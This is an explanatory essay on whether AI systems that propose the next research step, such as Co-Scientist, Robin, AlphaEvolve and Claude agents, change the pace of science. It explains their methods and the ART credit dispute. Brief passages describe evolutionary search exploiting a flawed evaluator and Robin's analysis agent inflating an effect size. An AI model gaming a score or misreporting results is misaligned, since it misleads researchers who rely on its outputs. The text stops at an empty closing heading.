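# Would AI systems that propose the next research step change the pace of scientific and engineering progress?

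## What it means for an AI system to propose the next research step

Research and product development advance through repeated choices about what to try next, such as which problem to take up, which explanation to pursue, which compound to make or which experiment to run. Scientists and engineers long made nearly all of these choices themselves and used computers for the work that followed. Some AI systems now suggest what to try. Google's Co-Scientist, a set of cooperating programs built on the company's Gemini model, proposes hypotheses for biologists to test. Another system, Robin, analyses the data from one experiment and recommends the next. Researchers described both systems in *Nature* in May 2026, according to *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026).

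AI systems that propose the next research step could change the pace of progress, its direction, or both. Pace is how quickly validated results or useful technologies arrive, and direction is which questions, methods and technologies receive effort.

### The research cycle in a battery laboratory

Imagine a team at a battery maker whose lithium-ion cells lose too much capacity in winter. The team works on the electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium ions between the cell's two electrodes. The electrolyte is usually a lithium salt dissolved in a blend of organic solvents, with small amounts of other chemicals added to protect the electrodes.

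Someone first decides that a battery's winter capacity deserves a year of work, ahead of charging speed, fire safety or cost. The team then chooses which explanation to pursue. The liquid electrolyte thickens in the cold, so a thinner solvent might help, or the problem may be the film that forms on one electrode, in which case a different additive would do more. Next, the team chooses which formulations to test, how many cells to use, the temperature, the number of charging rounds and the comparison. A technician fills the cells and leaves them on a charging rig for weeks, during which somebody must decide whether to pull a poor batch early or let it run. At the end, the cells with one additive hold their capacity at minus 20 degrees but swell in summer heat. The team starts the next round by deciding whether to try to fix the swelling, drop the additive or rethink its explanation of the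 film.

The research cycle is the repeated sequence of choosing a question, forming an idea, designing a test, running it and learning from the result. Validation means finding out by experiment, proof or use whether a proposal holds. The weeks on the charging rig are one form of validation, and a winter in customers' cars would be a slower and more demanding one.

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide scientific work in much the same way in *AI in Science*. Their stages are question generation, idea generation, design generation and testing. Their example is a search for a small-molecule drug. The question arises because no known molecule binds to a malfunctioning protein. The idea specifies a family of molecules that might bind to it and the criteria for success. Design produces specific molecules, and testing measures whether they bind. The first three stages produce a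 hypothesis, and the fourth tests it. The economists present the process as a straight line for simplicity but concede that real scientists backtrack, as the battery team does when the cells swell.

### Research tools and proposing systems

A research tool is an instrument or program that helps carry out a step people have already chosen, such as software that turns a charging rig's raw readings into a capacity curve. A proposing system is an AI system that suggests what a research or product team should try next, such as software that returns "additive 14, at two percent, next." The difference is whether the output settles what the team will try.

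Whether an AI system proposes the next research step depends more on how it is used than on which product it is. When a chemist uses a model to predict the freezing point of a solvent they already plan to try, the model is a tool. If the chemist instead runs it on a hundred thousand solvents and sorts the results, it produces a shortlist that determines which ones the chemist tests. Agrawal and colleagues make this point in technical terms: a model built only to predict can do the job of one built to generate, because a team can use its predictions to rank molecules for testing.

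Proposals also differ in scope. In the narrowest case, the system ranks candidates from a set that people have defined, such as two thousand combinations of additive and concentration. In a wider case, the system designs the experiment. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, had spent months with colleagues at a blackboard trying to find an arrangement of lasers, crystals and mirrors that would let them observe a particular quantum state. He gave the problem to Melvin, a program he had written, and had a proposed arrangement by morning, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* The physicists had set the goal and supplied the list of parts.

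The broadest thing an AI system can propose is the research question itself. Agrawal and colleagues describe two attempts by economists to get research questions from algorithms. Ludwig and Mullainathan started from the observation that a defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial, though nobody knew which features mattered. Their algorithm altered mug shots step by step to raise the predicted chance of release. People then compared the original and altered faces and identified two main differences, how well-groomed and how full-faced the person looked. A researcher looking through photographs would probably never have thought to ask about the second. In the other attempt, Mullainathan and Rambachan used a neural network to search for cases that contradict an existing theory of how people choose under risk, since such anomalies could lead to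 new research questions.

The scope of a question depends on who is asking, though. Which additive to use is a question for the chemist but a detail to the head of research, who may see winter capacity itself as one of ten possible projects. A claim that a system "chooses its own questions" should therefore also name the larger question that people had already fixed. Robin can use its findings to generate a new research question, as Thakur explains, but researchers had assigned it to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty with a grid of research stages and levels of machine autonomy, so that one system can rate high at one stage and low at another.

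Several familiar technologies test the definition.

A research tool can redirect a whole field without proposing anything. Few inventions have done more than the microscope to change what scientists ask, but it only shows what lies under the lens, and the person looking chooses the next slide. That person also has to learn to see with it. Agrawal and colleagues cite the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that practice teaches a microscopist to tell real structures from artefacts of the preparation.

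By the same test, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape into which a protein folds, is a research tool when a biologist uses it on a protein already under study. It becomes a component of a proposing system when a team runs it on thousands of invented proteins and makes only those with a promising predicted shape. Co-Scientist uses AlphaFold as such a component, alongside other resources.

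A program that picks the next reaction temperature is a proposing system, because its output determines the next trial. This is true even though people have already chosen the reaction, the range of temperatures and the yield they want, and the program outputs only a temperature, such as 74 degrees. The term doesn't imply that a system is clever or has a broad scope.

Whether a chatbot proposes the next research step depends on the request. A chemist who asks why electrolytes thicken in the cold is using it as a reference work, while one who asks for twenty additives worth testing is using it as a proposing system. It is a weak one if the list isn't reliably ranked, because the chemist still has to do most of the choosing. The microbiologists José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa gave Co-Scientist a question that they had already answered in the laboratory but not yet published. The system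 returned their own hypothesis among what Quanta Magazine calls "a collection of not very good ideas". They could recognise it at once because they had tested it. A group without the answer would have had to pick it out themselves or trust the system's ranking.

An AI system works in a closed loop when it proposes a test, runs it or has it run, and uses the result to choose the next one. Any gain could come from better choices of test, faster testing, or both. Comparing the system with an ordinary laboratory won't separate these effects unless someone runs the system's choices at human speed or human choices at the system's speed.

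The line between proposing a step and deciding on it is least clear when a person has to approve the suggestions. A chemist who tests every suggestion has handed over the decision, even if the project plan calls for human oversight, while the system has no effect on the research if the chemist ignores them all. Most users will fall somewhere between, perhaps choosing from the top ten suggestions based on which additive is in stock. With Co-Scientist, researchers set the objective and decide which proposals to test, so the same software could direct the work in one laboratory and have little influence in another. Its effect on progress depends on how many trials would have been different without it. Laboratories seldom record that, and the people involved may disagree about it. Robert Fickler, who worked on the Melvin experiment, thought the program had contributed speed more than insight.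 "I felt we could have come up with it as well," he told Quanta Magazine. "But we didn't."

### Discoverer or instrument

This uncertainty became a public dispute in September 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic compared the finding to the discovery of CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing technology, which also began when somebody noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA.

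The preprint describes fairly exactly which choices people made and which the agents made. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Anthropic's team gave the agents a single brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The announced system came from a side investigation, in which an agent looking through the DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. The agent counted the repeats and checked known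 systems and published papers for anything similar before writing up the find.

Anthropic named the system ART. It is found in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of an enzyme, a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. Human scientists at the company's new laboratory showed that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

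Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considered the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. Many biologists disagreed, for different reasons. In a widely shared post endorsed by the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, Lucas Harrington wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), granted that such systems are "really good at grunt work" when specialists direct them, but pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

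Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his own unpublished doctoral work had already described the same patterns. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions researchers who say they had studied these structures since 2022. Mestre had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this. Mestre told CNN that he could not prove it and thought it more plausible that the search relied on a good deal of prior knowledge and human direction.

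The dispute matters for the question of pace as well as for credit. If the agents reached the pattern independently, they did in a day work that had occupied specialists for much longer, which would be evidence of speed even though the pattern was already known in Copenhagen. If any of Mestre's work reached them, the episode is evidence of neither speed nor novelty. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two bodies of work, so it would be rash to use the case as evidence either way.

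The agents do meet the definition of a proposing system. Their reports determined which few leads, out of 200,000 clusters, people read about and then tested in the lab. People chose the question, the agents ranked and selected within it, and one agent followed up an oddity that the brief had not mentioned. This would be true even if Harrington is right that the discovery has yet to happen. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London seems to hold both views. According to Recul, he regards an agent using its own judgement about what matters in the data as a real shift, but thinks most of the work lies between spotting an interesting pattern and being able to call it useful knowledge.

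An MIT Technology Review article attributed part of the anger to AI companies presenting their products as discoverers in their own right, whereas earlier companies sold microscopes and supercomputers to scientists. According to a summary in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), the article complained that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot, but that judging it by whether Claude made a discovery allows only two verdicts, breakthrough or bust. Anthropic itself had taken a humbler line in February, when Fortune (2026) described it as promoting the idea that agents may matter more in "the unglamorous work between discoveries".

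Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can discover anything. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* describes a view it calls Cognitivist, which holds that a discoverer must exercise certain mental capacities, such as competence, awareness of one's own reasoning or general understanding, and that AI systems cannot make discoveries because they lack them. The paper rejects this requirement and defends an account of discovery that does not rest on such capacities. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts would have trouble agreeing on what counts as a discovery by an AI. The pace of progress does not depend on the answer. For example, who gets credit for the discovery will not affect whether ART can edit genes or how soon anyone finds out.

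### Whether judgement stays with people

A more consequential disagreement is over how much of the choosing machines can do. Agrawal and colleagues argue that human judgement will remain indispensable in at least some stages of research. They define judgement as the ability to recognise the practical significance and value of actual or possible states of the world. It includes being sensitive to context, weighing conflicting objectives, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. It overlaps heavily with what scientists call research taste, the skill of telling which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

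They argue that new ideas often combine old ones, and that there are far too many combinations to try, since thirty existing ideas already yield more than a billion. Somebody has to choose which part of that space to search, and then recognise when a combination is good enough to take forward. AI helps greatly where data are plentiful, because models trained on large datasets are good at filling in between known cases. But new questions often arise where data are thin. There the scientist makes what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called an abductive inference, which means noticing a surprising fact and considering a guess because it would make that fact unsurprising. Even when an algorithm produces hundreds of anomalies, someone still has to decide which are interesting and which are noise. In the mug-shot study, the program could alter the faces, but people had to identify the difference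 as "well-groomed".

The argument is persuasive as a description of how laboratories have used AI, but as a forecast it assumes that judgement is the human ability hardest for AI to emulate and will remain so for about ten years. Its proponents state this assumption openly, and add in a footnote that they do not rule out AI acquiring judgement eventually.

Someone who expects machines to learn judgement can challenge that point. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote in support, held that good hypotheses "cannot be constructed by rule". That objection is stronger against a program made of written rules than against a model that picks up regularities from examples, much as a doctoral student acquires taste by watching a supervisor reject ideas. Human judgement can also be flawed. Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's supervisor and later a Nobel laureate,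 blamed bias for the team's failure to find Melvin's lopsided design, since they wanted a symmetrical state and had looked for symmetrical arrangements. Costa said his own thinking had become "formatted".

The difficulty with this reply is that models have less data from which to learn judgement. They can learn which additives work from thousands of tested cells, but records of which research questions proved worth asking are scarcer, take years to accumulate, and leave out most of the questions that people dropped. When asked in 2025 whether a machine could ask a very good question, Penadés said he did not know. Guo and colleagues, writing in December 2026, still expect people to stay central to framing problems and to critical judgement, while AI takes over exploration and execution at scale. This matters for the pace of research because, if judgement stays scarce and human, the number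 of people who have it limits how much good research AI can support, a limit that would disappear if models learned it.

### Measuring pace

Counting the ideas a system proposes is an easy but misleading way to judge its effect on the pace of research. Suppose the battery laboratory can test 40 formulations a month and 2 of them work, a hit rate (the share of tested candidates that work) of 5 percent. A system that only lengthens the list of untested candidates from one hundred to ten thousand leaves the laboratory with 2 successes a month, because the charging rig is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole cycle however fast the other steps become. A system that doubles the hit rate gives the laboratory 4 successes a month.

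The direction of research can change while all these figures stay the same. If the system has extensive information about lithium salts but very little about sodium salts, the team may gradually shift towards lithium and still find two good formulations a month. The Melvin episode can be read as a change in speed or direction. Fickler saw a faster route to a design the group might have reached anyway, while Zeilinger saw a design outside the region where the group had been looking.

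People usually judge whether science is speeding up by one of four measures, and an AI system that proposes the next research step can raise some of them while lowering others.

Paper counts are the easiest measure of progress to collect. They rise when ideas and drafts take less work to produce, whether or not more of the ideas turn out to be correct. They also leave out results that companies keep secret, such as the formula for their best electrolyte.

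Time to a result is closer to what people mean by pace, but it depends on where the measurement starts and ends. Melvin produced its design overnight, but the experiment took four more years to work. Anthropic's agents took 21.5 hours to arrive at a pattern whose function is still unknown. Measuring only the time to a proposal will therefore suggest a transformation, even though the time to a validated result may have changed little.

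Research productivity is the rate of progress obtained from a given amount of research effort. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as the product of the team's productivity at each of their four stages, so a weak stage lowers overall productivity. They measure it as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues do, by dividing the growth rate of knowledge by the number of scientists. This measure is demanding because productivity stays constant only if a fixed workforce keeps knowledge growing at a constant percentage, which means adding more each year than the year before. Bloom's group found research productivity falling across a range of fields.

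A made-up case shows how the trend in research productivity depends on its definition. Ten scientists start with 100 working ideas and add 10 a year, so knowledge grows by 10 percent, or 1 percent per scientist. Years later, twenty scientists with 400 ideas add 24 a year. Knowledge now grows by 6 percent, or 0.3 percent per scientist, so research productivity measured this way has fallen by 70 percent. Yet each scientist contributes 1.2 new ideas a year, up from 1. Agrawal and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry shows this pattern and that, in an important sense, ideas there are getting easier to find. An AI system that proposes research steps could substantially raise the number of new ideas per scientist while the growth rate per scientist kept falling.

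Economic growth is the broadest measure and the slowest to respond. The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add a total of at most 0.9 percent to GDP over ten years. Another economist, Charles Jones, has asked what risks would be worth taking for growth of 10 percent every year, a figure he offered as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Much of the gap comes from what each of them counts. Acemoglu leaves out any change to the process of science, which he thinks unlikely to matter on a large scale within a decade, while Jones focuses mainly on faster production of ideas. Even so, in a later model that Jones built with Christopher Tonetti, automation leaves output only 4 percent above its previous path after twenty years, and 19 percent after forty, because the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. Under those assumptions, the battery team could double the rate at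 which it finds working formulations, and laboratories everywhere could make similar gains, with little effect on GDP for a generation.

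## How the systems arrive at a proposal

How much a system improves a laboratory's hit rate depends on how it generates and scores candidates. Four methods are common. A system can predict each candidate's result and the uncertainty of that prediction, search data for anomalies, use language models to criticise and rank hypotheses, or evolve programs using an automatic score.

### Bayesian optimisation

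Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing the next test when each test takes a lot of time or money. It needs a set of candidates, a number to maximise and a few results to start from. For the battery team, the candidates might be two thousand combinations of additive and concentration, and the number might be a cell's capacity at minus 20 degrees as a percentage of its capacity at room temperature.

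A statistical model, often of a kind known as a Gaussian process, uses the results so far to predict the outcome for every untested candidate. Each prediction has a mean, which is the best estimate, and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true result is likely to fall from that estimate. The deviation is small for candidates that resemble tested ones and large for unfamiliar ones. A rule then combines the two numbers into a score, and the laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score. One common rule is

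score = mean + k × standard deviation

where a larger k gives more weight to uncertainty. Suppose k is 2. Candidate A has a mean of 70 and a deviation of 2, so it scores 74. Candidate B has a mean of 66 and a deviation of 6, so it scores 78. The laboratory tests B, although A has the higher prediction, because B has more chance of being exceptional. If the errors follow a bell curve, B has about a 9 percent chance of exceeding 74, and A about 2 percent. The choice depends heavily on k, though. At k = 1 both candidates score 72, and at any lower value the laboratory tests A.

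Each result also changes the predictions for similar candidates. Suppose candidate C contains an additive much like B's and has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 5, for a score of 75. The model estimates the correlation between the two at 0.8. B's test result is 60, one standard deviation below its prediction. The model then lowers C's mean by 0.8 of C's standard deviation, from 65 to 61, and cuts the standard deviation from 5 to 3. C now scores 67, so the laboratory tests A next and may never spend weeks testing C.

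The method fails when the model is wrong about which candidates are alike. If it treats two additives as similar because they share a carbon backbone, but the film on the electrode depends on a side group, a poor result for one will wrongly count against the other. A model whose standard deviations are too small will keep proposing slight variations on the best formulation tested. With dozens of ingredients to vary, nearly every candidate is far from anything the team has tested, so the standard deviations no longer help much in choosing between them.

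Language models have begun to do this job too. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on deciding which experiments to run, using results from published laboratory measurements. In one task, the agent looks for the mixture of iron, cobalt and nickel that best resists demagnetisation. A language model can use chemical knowledge that isn't in the test results, but it doesn't automatically supply a standard deviation that anyone can check.

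### Searching data for anomalies

Someone must decide what to maximise before Bayesian optimisation can begin. A search for anomalies can begin earlier, when researchers have plenty of data but no hypothesis. In the two economic studies that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, one on mug shots and one on choice under risk, researchers first trained an algorithm to predict human decisions and then examined what it had learned.

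Ludwig and Mullainathan's face-altering procedure uses two neural networks. One predicts from a mug shot whether a judge will order detention, and the procedure alters the face in small steps, each in the direction that most changes this prediction. The other was trained to generate realistic faces and keeps the altered image looking like a photograph of a person. Without it, the procedure could change the prediction by adjusting scattered pixels, and a viewer would learn nothing. After people named grooming as the difference between the original and altered faces, the economists searched again for changes that grooming did not explain, which led them to a second feature, the fullness of the face.

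The program scores only the faces, by predicted chance of release, and not the hypotheses that people draw from them.

Mullainathan and Rambachan's search is more formal. It tests expected utility theory, the theory that people value a gamble by weighting the utility of each payoff by its probability. A single choice rarely contradicts the theory, because some utility function will fit it. The algorithm therefore searches for small sets of choices that no single utility function can fit. One part finds the utility function that best fits the choices a neural network predicts people will make. Another part changes the gambles to make the error of that best fit as large as possible.

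A long-known exception to the theory shows what such a set looks like. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Many of the same people prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

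which contradicts the second preference. Either choice is consistent with the theory, but the pair is not.

When this method fails, it is usually because the anomaly it found exists only in the predictive model and not in the world. The method searches for the cases where the model's predictions differ most from the theory's, and some of those will be the model's worst errors. Researchers therefore have to offer the gambles to real people, or check whether grooming predicts judges' actual decisions. Even a real anomaly comes without an explanation, as the ART repeats did.

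### Agents that criticise and rank hypotheses

Early discovery programs used hand-written rules to rediscover known physical laws. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) attributes these programs' limits partly to brittle ways of representing knowledge. Language models can work directly from published papers. A scientist gives Google's Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints and background documents. For the question that Penadés and Costa had already answered, the input was a one-page document and two research articles.

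The system described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) then turns the goal into criteria. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, safe and testable within the scientist's constraints. Next, a supervisor program assigns work to six agents, which all run on the same Gemini model with different instructions.

A generation agent reads papers and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. A reflection agent discards obviously flawed hypotheses after a quick check, searches the literature on the rest, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions and examine each one separately. A ranking agent runs a tournament between hypotheses, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the tournament can compare them with each other. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked ones. It adds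 its versions as new entries and keeps the originals, so that a good hypothesis isn't lost if its revision is worse.

The sixth agent, for meta-review, collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. If some reviews overlook whether a drug can pass from the blood into the brain, the added instruction makes later reviews check this. This improves the system during a run without retraining the model. In the 2026 version, most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

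The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players know well. Each hypothesis enters with a rating of 1,200. In the standard Elo formula, the expected score of one hypothesis against another is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) / 400))

A hypothesis rated 1,200 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36, against one rated 1,300, so it should win about 36 percent of the time. After the match, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the result and the expected score. With a maximum adjustment of 32 points, a common setting in chess, the lower-rated hypothesis would gain about 20 points for winning and lose about 12 for losing. Leading hypotheses compete in debates of several turns, while lower-ranked ones compete in a single comparison to save computation.

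Co-Scientist uses a language model to decide which hypothesis has the better case, whereas in chess the rules determine who has won. The rating therefore measures how well a hypothesis does by the model's judgments, and a high rating doesn't validate it. A hypothesis could beat many rivals and still fail its first experiment, and a tournament between false hypotheses would still produce a winner. Using the same model at every stage makes this worse, because an error in Gemini can shape the draft, go uncaught in the review and then help the hypothesis win the debate.

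To check the ratings against known answers, Gottweis and colleagues gave the system questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings tended to be correct more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. It is unclear how well this result carries over to open research questions. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth and may favour qualities other than accuracy.

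Researchers also filter proposals outside the tournament. In one search for new uses of old drugs, Co-Scientist considered 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, or 75,900 pairs. The researchers kept only pairs with a review score of at least 4 out of 5 and a near-certain score in a database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive. Oncologists then chose which of the remaining pairs to test, picking five drugs from thirty leading candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accordingly treats the quality of a proposal, the running of the experiment and physical validation separately, and credits Co-Scientist only with the proposals.

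### Evolving programs against an automatic score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a test that a computer can run, instead of a debate, to judge candidate solutions. It searches for programs, so it suits problems whose solutions people can write as code. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used the system, the user writes a statement of the problem and supplies an initial program, typically a naive one. The user also needs an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score.

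AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It draws earlier programs from a database and places them in a prompt, and language models suggest changes. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best correct ones go into the database for use in later prompts. The language models do not learn from the problem, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so all the progress accumulates in the stored programs.

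If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if some types score poorly for now.

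The Zarankiewicz problem shows why the approach can work so well. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the largest number of ones that fit into a grid of zeros and ones without any four ones forming the corners of a rectangle. A three-by-three grid can hold six. For large grids the answer is generally unknown, but a computer can count the ones and check for rectangles quickly and without error. The evaluator gives zero to any grid that breaks the rule and otherwise returns the number of ones. Unlike an Elo rating, a high score comes with proof, because the grid itself shows that this many ones can fit.

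The language model can write a program that searches for the grid instead of writing down the grid directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly worked in a "search mode", in which the programs it evolved were search procedures. One call to the language model takes a lot of computation, but it produces a procedure that an ordinary processor can use to try a great many constructions, with little computation for each.

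The weakness of evolutionary search is that it exploits any gap between the score and what the user wanted. If a careless evaluator for the three-by-three grid checks for rectangles only between neighbouring rows, a program can fill the top and bottom rows with ones, put a single one in the middle row and score seven, which is impossible under the real rule. The same thing happens less visibly with data. According to *CVEvolve* (2026), which concerns software for processing scientific data, a search can fit its programs too closely to the examples it scores them on, unless the developers hold back other examples for a final test.

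In AlphaEvolve, people also design the search loop, including how it picks parents and which candidates it keeps. *AgentDiscover* (2026) hands those decisions to an autonomous agent and leaves only the scoring to a fixed verifier, so the agent controls the search but cannot change how success is measured.

### How laboratory results enter Robin's next proposal

In biology, the score often has to come from an experiment. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to use experimental results in its next round of proposals. Robin combines three language-model agents: Crow for short literature searches, Falcon for long reports and Finch for data analysis. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the system's work on dry age-related macular degeneration.

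Robin started with the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and had Crow write a report on a laboratory test for each. A language-model judge compared the reports in pairs. The winning test measured how well cells from the layer behind the retina engulf debris, which they do less well with age. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might help the cells engulf debris, and the judge compared those as well.

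Robin turns the comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength, s, and sets the chance that candidate i beats candidate j at

s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

A candidate of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Elo uses the same equation on a different scale, but it adjusts the ratings after every match, while Robin estimates all the strengths together. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and Robin compares a random 300 of them.

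Experts compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and another language model used their choices to write the judge's prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88 percent of the time and the experts 61 percent. This makes the judge's rankings more stable, but they could still be consistently wrong. The comparison measured agreement with experts, whose own choices had not yet been tested in experiments.

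People then tested the top five proposals, using fluorescent beads instead of the debris Robin had suggested because they had beads available. Finch analysed the measurements and found that Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased engulfing. Robin used the result to recommend a follow-up experiment to see which genes the compound switched on, and to produce a new list of drugs. People tested ten of these drugs, including another ROCK blocker, ripasudil, which did better than Y-27632 in the same test.

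In Bayesian optimisation, a result changes the mean and deviation predicted for every similar candidate by a calculable amount. In Robin, the result instead becomes a written finding that a language model takes into account when it makes its next list, so nobody can directly calculate how much the first round contributed to the choice of ripasudil. Researchers could estimate that contribution by having Robin redo the second list without the first-round results and comparing the two versions.

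Errors in the analysis can also affect the next proposal. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also removed background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so it does not obviously explain the gap. The loop can still choose the right drug if Finch exaggerates every drug's effect to a similar degree, but if the exaggeration varies, the next round may pursue the wrong one. Robin can run ten separate Finch analyses and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that all ten share.

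FutureHouse wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This somewhat overstates the AI's role, because experts' preferences shaped the ranking and Finch relied heavily on prompts that specialists had refined. The developers also noticed that Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps.

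### Grounded proposals and novel ones

Scientists want a proposal to be both new and supported by existing evidence, but these aims conflict. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how language-model agents tuned for caution tend to propose what is already known, while those tuned for originality are more likely to make mistakes.

The new part of a well-supported proposal can be small, as it was when Robin proposed ripasudil. Researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, and Robin's literature search had also turned up a paper in which Y-27632 improved engulfing in human retinal cells. Robin connected these findings to the dry form, which Ghareeb and colleagues believe nobody had done before. Some readers called the idea obvious in retrospect, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.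 Robin's developers conceded that it was no "move 37", a reference to the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. But an obvious link can still be very valuable if nobody has made it. Ghareeb and colleagues point to several drugs that gained new uses years after the key findings were published.

Robin also proposed improving engulfing by altering the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental compound that nobody has given to humans. FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal of that mechanism. Doctors know much more about the safety of ripasudil, which is already used to treat glaucoma, so the more original idea needs more validation before anyone can use it.

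Bayesian optimisation makes this trade-off explicit. A higher k directs the laboratory towards unfamiliar candidates, and a team can see how much predicted performance it is giving up. Language-model agents have no equally clear control. Co-Scientist has an instruction to think "out of the box" and a review that checks for novelty, but neither measures how likely an unusual idea is to be true. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the project, wants models that recognise when they do not know something. He points to AlphaFold, which gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein structure. Google DeepMind regards this kind of calibration as an unsolved problem for open-ended scientific reasoning.

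Without results from carrying out an idea, a judge has to rely on how novel or feasible it appears on paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites a large human study in which reviewers rated language models' research ideas as slightly less feasible than experts' ideas but more novel. The advantage in novelty disappeared once people carried the ideas out.

### What the search leaves out

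A system cannot propose a candidate outside its search space. Bayesian optimisation will never suggest an additive that isn't on the chemist's list, however many rounds it runs. Robin's limits are less obvious. Once it had chosen to test drugs on a single type of retinal cell in a dish, a drug that worked by calming immune cells elsewhere in the eye would have shown no benefit.

Gaps in the literature also affect what a system proposes. Co-Scientist, as Gottweis and colleagues described it in 2025, reads only open-access papers, and these seldom report failed experiments. An experienced scientist may know that three laboratories tried an idea and gave up without publishing. The system may find no trace of those attempts and rate the idea as novel.

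Evolutionary search has the strictest requirement because it cannot start without an evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack a cheap, clear and reliable evaluator. A team also cannot simply borrow one from another field. *EPOCH* (2026) sets common rules for what evidence a machine-made discovery needs, but leaves the checking to validators built for each domain. Questions whose answers are easy to score are therefore the easiest to hand to such a system, whether or not they are the most important.

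Even a good evaluator may omit something that its users care about but have never had to write down. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Often they could specify what they wanted only after they saw early results. The battery team would have the same problem if it scored additives only on capacity at minus 20 degrees. The system could keep recommending additives that make the cells swell in summer, and each would look like a success until someone tested it in the heat. Once the team adds swelling to the score, the same software may recommend different additives.

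## The view that better choice of the next step speeds discovery

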